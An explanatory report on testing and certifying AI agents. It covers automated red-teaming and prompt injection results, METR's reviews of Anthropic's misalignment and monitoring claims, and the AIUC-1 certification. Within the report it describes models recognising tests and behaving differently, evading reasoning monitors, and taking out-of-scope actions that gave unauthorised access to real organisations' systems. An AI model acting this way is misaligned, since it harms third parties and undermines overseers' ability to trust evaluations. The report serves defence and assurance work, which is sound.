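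By July 2026, OpenAI had a more general attacker called GPT-Red, which covers email, coding and other tasks as well as browsing. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *GPT-Red*, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter announcement, adds some results. GPT-Red trains alongside a group of defending models. It earns a reward when an attack works, and a defender earns one when it resists the attack and still completes the user's task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop working and GPT-Red has to find new ones. GPT-Red may change only material that a real attacker could plausibly control, such as one search result, and earns nothing for an attack that breaks this rule.

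OpenAI then trains the models it sells on GPT-Red's attacks. For example, an early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time. After training on such attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted all but about 4% of them.

The other results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on where the attacks came from.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Attacks that people wrote for Gray Swan's Arena in 2025 | All failed |
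| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message | 0.05% succeeded |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in a copy of the Arena | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of training | The model resisted between about 50% and 89%, depending on the test |

The 0.05% figure is the least informative, because the same attacker helped to train the model. The last row better indicates how the model would handle something unfamiliar. For part of that row, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI also kept whole sets of tasks out of training, including all agentic coding tasks. Wallace and colleagues warn that errors in the tests sometimes prevent any model from scoring 100%, so some of the recorded failures may not be real.

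In the copy of the Arena, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. But Wallace and colleagues note that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try, and that it has had less training on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation. At least four of DeepKeep's nine findings took more than one message, so a company that relied only on an attacker like GPT-Red could miss failures that a few patient people would find.

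OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system, an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. The tests had three goals, set in advance, so a reader can tell exactly what counted as a success. GPT-Red had to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It practised on a simulation and then achieved all three on the real agent. When OpenAI published the results, new safeguards were still being tested and there was no retest to report.

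Few deployers could copy this programme, because training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the final training stage of one of OpenAI's recent production models. A company that rents GPT-5.6 benefits from the training but still has to test its own guardrails.

Anthropic publishes prompt injection results with its new models. The Decoder reports that, for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, attacks on its browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its system card. These figures can't show whether Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's, because the companies used different attackers, scenarios and numbers of attempts.

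### Why the attacks need to vary

Training on successful attacks works less well if the attacks are too similar. An automated attacker rewarded for each success tends to repeat whatever worked before. Early versions of GPT-Red did this when they trained against a single defender, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, cite an experiment in which narrow training seems to have backfired. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained a small model on a mixture of fixed and automatically generated attacks, and the generated ones clustered around two templates. After training, one family of attacks that the model had not seen succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

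The rise of 5 percentage points could be due to chance, given that He and colleagues used 420 test cases for fixed attacks. Across all the unseen fixed attacks, the average success rate fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, so the training made the model safer overall. It may also have made the model less useful, since the model completed 48 of 97 ordinary tasks after training, down from 60. The experiment is a reason to check unseen attack families separately, because the average can improve even when the model gets worse against one family.

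He and colleagues then rewarded their attacker for variety as well as success. During that run, the success rate for another unseen family fell from 50% to 20%. Without the reward for variety, it rose from 20% to 25%. The two runs began at very different levels and ended only 5 points apart, so the results modestly support varied training.

There is stronger evidence that variety makes red-teaming itself more informative. Damianakis and Psounis built an attacker called AutoPI, which works through a list of 34 techniques. They measure its variety as follows:

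technique coverage = techniques with at least one success ÷ all techniques on the list

AutoPI attacked an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, in two ways, with up to 529 attempts per scenario. When it kept refining one strong attack, it succeeded in 67% of scenarios and used 20 of the 34 techniques. When it worked through the list of techniques instead, it succeeded in 43% of scenarios and used 31. A company that judged the two exercises by attack success rate would prefer the one that found fewer kinds of weakness.

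The list is the researchers' own. Damianakis and Psounis didn't train a model on AutoPI's attacks, so they haven't shown that the wider search produces a safer agent.

An attacker that is free to try anything can still underuse a method that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, in which the model held out in 60% of scenarios against a general attacker with 150 attempts, but in only 36% against an attacker restricted to one method. The general attacker could have used the same method but evidently didn't use it enough.

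According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that training can leave gaps of this kind. When it trained Opus 5.5 to recognise attacks in material that its tools retrieve, early versions became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that a user had pasted. This is another reason for the online shop to test every route by which text reaches its agent.

### When to test again

An agent can become easier to attack even if nobody changes it, because attackers learn. GPT-5.1 hadn't changed when GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that beat it about 95% of the time, but any earlier test without that attack would have made it look safer than it was. This is a reason to test agents on a schedule. AWS recommends automated tests both on a schedule and each time a company deploys an agent, plus regular exercises led by people. It doesn't set a single interval, but advises companies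 to test riskier agents more often. AWS sells an automated testing service, so it benefits from frequent testing, though the advice seems sound.

Changes to the agent also call for a retest if they are material, meaning large enough to reopen the assessment. AIUC gives financial firms a list of material changes. The table groups them under headings and adds an example of each from the shop.

| What changes | Example at the online shop |
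| --- | --- |
| Model, provider or safety settings | The developer releases a new version of the model |
| Instructions, information sources or guardrails | Staff rewrite the refund policy in the system prompt |
| Data | The order database starts to hold phone numbers |
| Tools and connected systems | The agent can issue store credit |
| Permissions and approval limits | The refund limit rises from $100 to $250 |
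| Memory, autonomy or work with other agents | The agent remembers customers between emails |
| Monitoring, recovery and human oversight | Staff stop reviewing a weekly sample of replies |
| Hosting and suppliers | The shop moves to another cloud provider |
| Scale, customers or purpose | The shop starts selling in a second country |
| Threats, incidents and performance | Another shop reports a new kind of refund fraud |

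After a change, AIUC generally prefers a targeted reassessment to repeating every test, provided the company can show which parts of the system the change does not affect. A company that repeated every test each time would soon stop making changes or stop testing. If the shop raises its refund limit, it should repeat the tests of refunds, approvals and split payments, but it can probably skip those for leaks of personal details. If a change takes the agent outside its operating envelope, as store credit does, the shop still has to decide again whether to deploy it.

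The effects of changing the model are harder to contain, because the model affects everything the agent does. A newer model is also not necessarily safer. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was better than Opus 4.7 at refusing malicious requests but somewhat less robust in several agentic contexts, including prompt injection. A shop that upgraded without retesting could have weakened its agent while believing it had improved it. Suppliers also make some changes without the shop's involvement, so its contracts should require them to give notice. AIUC includes such obligations in its list of evidence.

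After an incident or a near miss, the company should first reproduce the failure in a copy of the system, since otherwise it can't tell whether a fix works. It should then look for the same weakness elsewhere. If a customer got two refunds for one order, the shop should check whether the agent would also issue two store credits, or a refund and a credit. It should also run the same tests on any other agent that uses the same payment tool.

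### Turning a fixed failure into a permanent test

A regression test checks that an old failure hasn't returned. The shop could turn the double refund into one like this:

1. Save the email, the order data, the agent's version and the result.
2. Define a pass by the payment record, such as "the order has no more than one refund", instead of by what the agent says.
3. Run the test on the unfixed version. If that version passes every time, the test isn't reproducing the failure.
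4. Run it on the fixed version, together with a legitimate refund that should go through.
5. Add both cases to the tests that run after every change.

The number of runs in steps 3 and 4 depends on how often the failure occurred. The double refund happened in 3 of 20 tries. At that rate, an unfixed agent would pass ten independent runs in a row about 20% of the time, but 30 in a row less than 1% of the time. Once the payment system itself blocks second refunds, a few runs are enough to check that the rule is still switched on.

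The shop should also write several variations of the original attack and keep some of them from whoever makes the fix. Otherwise the developer may block only one wording and leave the weakness in place. OpenAI separates the attacks it uses for training from those it uses for testing, which serves the same purpose on a much larger scale. AWS advises companies to keep a full version history of their scenarios and results, which also lets an auditor see whether anyone has removed a difficult test.

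A set of regression tests should have a pass rate close to 100%, because the company has already fixed every failure in it. A lower rate signals a problem, but even a perfect rate is weak evidence of how the agent will handle new attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 Arena but only about half of the attacks in its hardest withheld test. There was a similar gap when He and colleagues tested seven published defences on a small model. Averaged across the defences, the most successful fixed attack worked 21.7% of the time, and the most successful attack that adapted to the defence worked 41.8% of the time. Part of that gap may arise because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases selected for being vulnerable.

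The shop should therefore report results for old and new attacks separately. "All 85 past failures remain fixed, and in 60 hours new testers found two more" is more useful than a combined pass rate of 98%. The shop then adds the two new failures to its remediation record, and its next set of regression tests has 87 cases.

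## METR's review of Anthropic: how outsiders check a developer's claims

Anthropic and OpenAI run many of the tests behind their own safety claims, and customers can repeat few of them. Outside assessors can sometimes check more. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times since 2025. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that the developer didn't intend. They agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence for that claim weak.

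Anthropic's models work as agents inside the company, with access to its systems, and the company has to show that they are under control. This is similar to the problem an online shop has with refunds, though the stakes are much higher.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The section on misalignment assesses the risk that a model misuses its access to an organisation's systems in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low", and Anthropic said the evidence might still support that rating.

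The argument consists of eight claims. These four matter most here:

- Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely, and that Anthropic hasn't noticed, is very unlikely.
- If a model is misaligned in known ways, or only in certain situations, Anthropic will probably prevent a catastrophe.
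- If the misalignment is widespread and unnoticed, Anthropic is only "somewhat likely" to prevent one.

Anthropic's case for prevention depends partly on the probability of a series of events. A misaligned model would probably have to make several attempts, some of them would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitoring would detect at least one, and staff would then respond. The calculation of coverage and detection is the same as for the purchasing agent, but applied to a whole company.

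Much of the argument depends on the claim about covert capabilities. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, Anthropic's failure to find any would be weak evidence that there was none. Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

### Why METR agreed

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, so the review involved no new tests or inspection of Anthropic's systems.

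METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

A simplified calculation shows why the reason matters:

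risk = chance that the model attempts serious harm × chance that it is capable of it × chance that the controls fail

The figures in this table are invented.

| Case | Attempts harm | Capable of it | Controls fail | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today's model, weak controls | 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.005% |
| More capable model, weak controls | 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.5% |
| More capable model, strong controls | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |

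An assessor could fairly rate a model's risk as low even if its controls fail half the time, because the model isn't capable enough to do much harm. If the developer then switches to a more capable model and keeps the same controls, the risk could rise a hundredfold. A customer who took the low rating as evidence of good controls would not expect this. Llama 3.1 8B's good score on one of the benchmarks in SafeAudit probably also reflected limited capability.

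The doubt about Anthropic's methods is a separate problem. A method that would produce a "low" rating whatever the true risk provides no evidence, even when the rating is right. Suppose a reader is 70% confident at first that the risk is low. If 95% of low-risk models and 80% of high-risk models would get a "low" rating, that rating should raise the reader's confidence only to about 73%. If just 10% of high-risk models would get it, the reader could be about 96% confident.

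METR had previously accepted a conclusion while rejecting the evidence offered for it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own evaluations, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field, supported the conclusion.

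METR reached another mixed verdict in November, after seeing much more of Anthropic's internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What the public version left out

Anthropic withheld some of the examples in its internal Risk Report from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of all 186 published pages could therefore have been too confident in the monitoring.

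Companies have good reasons to withhold some examples, because describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the most sensitive examples are often the ones in which a control failed, so public accounts of security controls tend to look better than the full record, even if nobody intends to mislead. Published evidence about monitoring is therefore likely to be closer to a best case than to a typical one.

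When a developer withholds evidence, a reviewer can partly correct for this by stating whether the withheld material changed the conclusion, and in which direction. METR negotiated the right to disclose this kind of information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

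Anthropic says it made these redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. A committee of British MPs asked about them, and White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied by letter on 4 December. White refused to provide the unredacted report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions about the pace of research, but didn't address the October review of misalignment. Anthropic commented on that review before METR published it, which led to minor changes but didn't alter any conclusion.

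### Checking the work or testing the claim

An August 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, helps classify outside assessments. An assessor can check the developer's own work or test the same claim by another method. In its October review, METR checked Anthropic's work. This kind of check can reveal a gap in the reasoning, but not a fault that Anthropic's own tests missed.

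Using another method can change the answer and raise possibilities that rechecking a developer's arithmetic would miss. In its study of Anthropic's research, METR used the company's version of an index of model capabilities. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on this index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

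Assessors can combine several activities, each with its own blind spot.

| Activity | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect settings and logs | Whether a control was on, and what it checked | Actions that never reached the control |
| Sample incidents and past runs | Failures in use, and how staff responded | Rare failures, and records outside the sample |
| Rerun the developer's tests | Mistakes in running or scoring them | Situations that the tests leave out |
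| Run new tests | Failures that the developer didn't look for | Anything the assessor lacked the time or access to try |
| Interview staff | How people use a control in practice | Problems that staff don't know about or won't discuss |

Cryptographic proof that a guardrail ran can support an inspection of the logs.

Past runs are useful only if the assessor has all of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search for incidents started from an incomplete list. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In August, before METR's review, Anthropic was collecting the complete records it needed to share with METR when it found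 a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. An assessor could not have done this by random sampling. If each incident occupied one record, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a 1 in 12,000 chance of including any of the four. Assessors looking for rare failures have to choose records by risk, but they should also sample some that the first scan discarded, in case it missed something.

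The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in a classifier, a guardrail related to chemical and biological weapons. Comparing the number of requests that should have reached the classifier with the number in its logs each month might have revealed the gap much sooner.

### Access and independence

METR's access has varied widely. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, internal documents and written answers, and it interviewed staff. For its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

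METR's pre-release evaluations have been narrower. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one staff interview, and added a few tests of its own. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks and warned that its work didn't verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. Both summaries appeared in Anthropic's system cards. A buyer who sees METR's name in a system card could easily mistake it for a general endorsement, so the statement of scope is as important as the findings.

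The terms of publication have varied too.

| METR's assessment in 2026 | Main access | Anthropic's control over the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Company information and ten working days of testing | Could review and edit METR's draft, with METR approving the final text |
| Misalignment, October | The internal Risk Report | Could redact or veto the review, but did neither |
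| Pace of research, November | Eleven weeks at the company, about 15 interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

METR saw only one document for its October review and published the review without redactions. The November study drew on far more evidence that the public can't see. Two cases don't prove a general rule, but this trade-off between access and openness will probably recur, because an assessor with more access sees more confidential information. Readers then have to rely more on the assessor's judgement and honesty.

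METR's access is still increasing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The October review, published five days later, was done under the older terms because METR had agreed to do it before the change.

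Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that none of this makes METR a real check on the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

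The objection about authority seems right. METR can publish criticism, but it can't order Anthropic to fix a control or delay a model. Bank supervisors often have that kind of authority over banks. Staffing also limits what METR can check. The November study used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, at a company with hundreds of millions of records.

The evidence on independence is more mixed. METR received free use of the models for that study but took no payment from Anthropic, so it avoided the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays for its own review. It has also repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, which suggests it doesn't simply approve whatever it sees. But social ties could still affect which questions it asks or how it interprets ambiguous evidence. A second assessor without those ties would be a better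 safeguard than further disclosures.

### When a model recognises a test

Even an independent assessor with full access has trouble if the model behaves differently during tests. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test evaluation awareness. In its March review of Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave this as its main disagreement with Anthropic, since awareness might have weakened the results of the company's alignment tests. The effect on a measured failure rate is easy to calculate:

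measured rate = share of tests recognised × failure rate when recognised + share not recognised × failure rate when not recognised

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured failure rate is 8%. If the next version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 2%. The developer could report that failures have fallen by three quarters, although customers would see no improvement.

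Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether something like this has happened. In the institute's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models were off. The 9 runs are therefore strong evidence about what the model might do without those safeguards, but not about how often customers would encounter such behaviour.

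The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, and that newer models behaved better. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested, in which case they may be no safer for customers.

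*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined models' internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages don't show how awareness changed the models' behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of that. The audit understates the risk if awareness made a model more careful, and overstates it if the model took more liberties because it thought nothing was real.

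OpenAI has a similar problem. Its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but if it recognised more of them, the similar scores are weaker evidence that the two models behave alike. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which is where assessors often look for signs that a model suspects a test.

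An assessor can measure the effect by running the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, such as invented company names. Records of real use are better evidence because they contain no test to recognise, but they are usually confidential. A guardrail outside the model, such as the shop's refund limit, works the same way whether or not the agent recognises a test.

### How many agents have outside tests

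Most deployers can't find even this much scrutiny of the agents they buy. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found published internal safety results for only 5 of its 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of those 23 may have been tested privately, and developers may have published results for others since the end of 2025.

A deployer whose vendor publishes nothing can still ask for some of what METR received: written answers to specific questions, an interview with the people who run the controls, and permission to test a copy of the agent. The deployer should also ask which results the vendor has withheld and whether those results would make the controls look better or worse. The vendor may have good reasons not to share the details, but it should be able to answer that question.

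## AIUC-1: a certificate that requires quarterly attacks

If a vendor won't open its systems to a reviewer like METR, a deployer can still ask whether the agent has a certificate. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, and a company must let outsiders attack its agent at least every three months to keep its certificate.

AIUC, the US firm behind the refund example, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser compares it with SOC 2, an audit report that software companies commonly show customers as evidence of good security. SOC 2 doesn't cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection, which AIUC-1 aims to cover. AIUC is still a young company, and *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that it has raised $40 million.

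The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its comments to the FSB, has 51 active requirements. They cover data and privacy (8), security (10), safety (12), reliability (4), accountability (15) and society (2). Only six call for regular testing by outsiders, and most of the others call for policies, settings, logs or plans. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits companies against the standard, notes that AIUC updates it every quarter. On that schedule, a revision was due in October, so a company applying now should check for changes since July.

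### Who does what

| Task | Who does it |
| --- | --- |
| Write the standard and accredit the auditors | AIUC |
| Choose the agent to certify and the auditor | The company that wants the certificate |
| Look for gaps before the audit | AIUC, with the company |
| Collect evidence about the controls and write the report | An accredited auditor |
| Test the agent, at least quarterly | AIUC |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
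| Sell insurance for certified agents | AIUC |

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, says that companies with several agents usually start with the riskiest ones, and that most companies finish the audit in four to eight weeks. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says that certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate lasts 12 months, provided testing continues at least every three months.

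The short audit limits what a first certificate can show. An auditor can confirm in four weeks that the online shop's $100 refund limit is switched on, but four weeks of logs are weak evidence that it will stay on. A renewal may be more informative because the auditor can review a year of logs and several rounds of tests.

Other organisations have started to build on the standard. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 to its STAR registry, a public list that buyers use to check providers' security. Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company, mentions in announcing its own certificate that the alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, so the listing isn't an independent endorsement. Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation as an assessor in November, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also advertises the certificate.

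The most important partner may be the AICPA, the US accountants' body that governs SOC 2. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the partnership in October. The joint offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot and expects the full launch in early 2027.

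### Guardrails and the tests that go with them

Each main guardrail requirement in AIUC-1 has at least one corresponding test. The standard doesn't list them in pairs, but most of the matches are clear from the wording.

| Guardrail requirement | Evidence that the guardrail exists | Matching test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect hostile input (B002) | Alert settings, logs of suspected attacks, quarterly reviews of detection rules | Red-teaming, including prompt injection (B001) |
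| Filter input in real time (B005) | Filter settings, thresholds for blocking or warning | Red-teaming (B001) |
| Prevent unauthorised actions (B006) | Limits on the services an agent can reach, alerts when it tries others | Red-teaming with simulated malicious tool calls (B001), tool-call tests (D004) |
| Prevent harmful outputs (C003) | Content filters, restrictions on risky advice | Harmful-output tests (C010) |
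| Prevent out-of-scope outputs (C004) | Blocked topics, log of violations | Out-of-scope tests (C011) |
| Prevent high-risk outputs specific to the agent (C005) | Filters matched to the company's own list of risks | Tests of those risks (C012) |
| Prevent invented facts (D001) | Fact checks, required citations | Tests for invented facts (D002) |
| Restrict unsafe tool calls (D003) | List of approved tools, checks on arguments, transaction limits, tool-call logs | Tool-call tests (D004) |

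An assessor can confirm from the settings and logs that a guardrail exists and ran, but needs the tests to see whether it stops what it should. The assessor learns most by comparing the logs and settings with the test results. Suppose the testers attempted 400 prompt injections and the company's detector logged 340 of them. The detection rate would be 85%, which the company couldn't calculate from its log alone because a detector doesn't record the attacks it misses.

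AIUC asks companies to write their own list of risks (C001) and use it to decide what the out-of-scope, customer-defined and tool-call tests cover. If the shop forgets to list "sends a refund to the wrong account", the testers may well think of it anyway, but the requirements don't guarantee that they will try it.

None of the six testing requirements explicitly requires tests with ordinary requests that the agent should carry out. The standard makes it optional to evaluate input filters for false alarms. A buyer should also ask for the agent's success rate on normal work.

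For each requirement, the standard separates controls that a company should have from those it may have. Several controls that earlier cases showed to be valuable are optional, including human approval for sensitive tool calls and logs that reveal deleted or altered entries. Two whole requirements are also optional: flagging high-risk outputs for human review (C007) and letting users pause or stop the agent (C009). A certified refund agent might therefore pay customers without any human involvement and keep logs that an employee could edit without detection.

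Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society requirements, because documentation alone can satisfy them. The July text supports this concern for the two society requirements, which cover cyberattacks and weapons such as biological ones. The only evidence a company should have for either is test results from the developer of the underlying model, and those are weak evidence about the agent. The concern seems weaker for safety, where the standard requires outside tests every three months.

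### The refund example from risk to decision

AIUC's refund example contains no test results, so the right-hand column of this table adds invented figures for the online shop. In this version, the shop's agent can refund the card used for the order or send a bank transfer to customers whose card has expired.

| Step | AIUC's example | The shop's record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Unauthorised refund or wrong payment tool | A thief gets money that belongs to the shop or another customer |
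| Control objective | The agent uses only approved tools, within its limits | Two approved payment tools, up to $100 without approval |
| Configuration | Tool permissions and checks (D003.1), rate or transaction limits (D003.2) | Both tools on the approved list, $100 limit switched on |
| Logs | Tool-call records (D003.3) | 2,300 payments last quarter, all within the limit or approved |
| Supplemental control | Human approval (D003.4) | Staff approve payments above $100 |
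| Acceptance criteria | Recorded in the report | No transfers to a stranger's account, and undeserved card refunds in at most 5% of tries |
| Independent test | Unauthorised actions, restricted data and out-of-scope decisions (D004.1) | 250 tries at getting money |
| Finding | Recorded, with severity | 6 transfers to a stranger's account (high), 10 undeserved card refunds (low) |
| Fix and retest | Recorded | Transfer tool removed from the agent, no transfers in 250 new tries |
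| Residual risk | Recorded | Undeserved card refunds of about $720 a month |
| Decision | The institution decides | Approved, with a pause if losses exceed $1,500 in a month |

In this example, the agent used only approved tools, and each of the six bad transfers was below $100. An auditor who checked only whether the configuration and logs matched the shop's policy would have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in the policy. The shop should never have given the agent a tool that could send money to any account a customer named, and it took an attack to reveal this.

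Removing the tool is a more reliable fix than giving the model another instruction, but the retest should still include honest customers with expired cards. They now need help from staff, and if the agent only tells them that no refund is possible, the fix will have solved the security problem but created a customer-service problem.

The $720 comes from a simple estimate:

monthly loss = dishonest claims × share that succeed × average refund

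With 300 dishonest claims a month, a 4% success rate (10 of 250) and an average refund of $60, the loss is $720. The true success rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, which would raise the loss to $1,260. Both figures are below the shop's limit of $1,500, but the number of dishonest claims is probably the largest uncertainty, because the shop can only guess how many of the claims it receives are dishonest.

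AIUC recommends that someone independent of the agent's developers and operators challenge the test plan and its thresholds. This matters for the 5% criterion because, if the head of payments had set it after seeing the results, the shop could have picked any figure above 4% and declared success.

AIUC also recommends that logs record what happened instead of relying on the model's account of its reasoning. In the shop's case, the useful facts are the tool, amount, destination, permissions and any approval. The agent might have explained one of the bad transfers by writing "customer confirmed the new account", but that note wouldn't show that the customer had confirmed it. AIUC would let a company keep such explanations as long as it treats them as unverified.

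The shop itself decides whether to accept the remaining risk. A larger retailer might accept the same losses without discussion, and a charity that refunds donations might not accept them.

### Which agent the certificate covers

The certificate KPMG announced this year, the first for a Big Four accounting firm, covered one agent, aIQ Capture. CFO Dive reports that the agent interviews KPMG's staff by voice and turns their expertise into material for client work. The certificate is good evidence about aIQ Capture but almost none about KPMG's other AI tools. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli said that the certificate is evidence of rigour but doesn't provide immunity from risk.

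Other announcements are harder to interpret. BlackLine says it is the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A platform can contain many agents, and customers may connect each one to different tools. Customers would need the audit report to find out whether the certificate covers the agent they plan to use, with the connections and permissions they plan to give it.

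Zeltser first objects that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor can choose what to call an agent and which of its agents to submit. The vendor can also choose which tools, data and operating setting to include. A vendor could certify a version that only reads orders, then sell customers a version that also issues refunds. Zeltser tells buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to be suspicious of a report that refers only to "the agent".

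AIUC has addressed part of this. Its submission to the FSB refers to published guidance on scoping, which takes account of an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment. The submission also proposes two definitions for the FSB's glossary, one of an AI agent and a broader one of an "agentic system", which includes the tools, data, permissions and people around the agent. The July text of AIUC-1 contains neither definition. The scoping guidance should make it harder to leave out an important tool by accident, though the vendor still chooses which agent to submit.

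### No published pass mark

The July requirements specify how often outsiders must test an agent but set no maximum attack success rate for any of the six tests. Companies define their own severity grades and thresholds for human review. AIUC may well apply pass marks when it decides whether to issue a certificate, but a buyer can't find them in the requirements.

Two certified agents could therefore differ as much as the most and least robust models in Gray Swan's Arena, and a buyer who knew only that both had passed couldn't tell. Knowing how many scenarios were tested wouldn't help the buyer without the results for each kind of attack.

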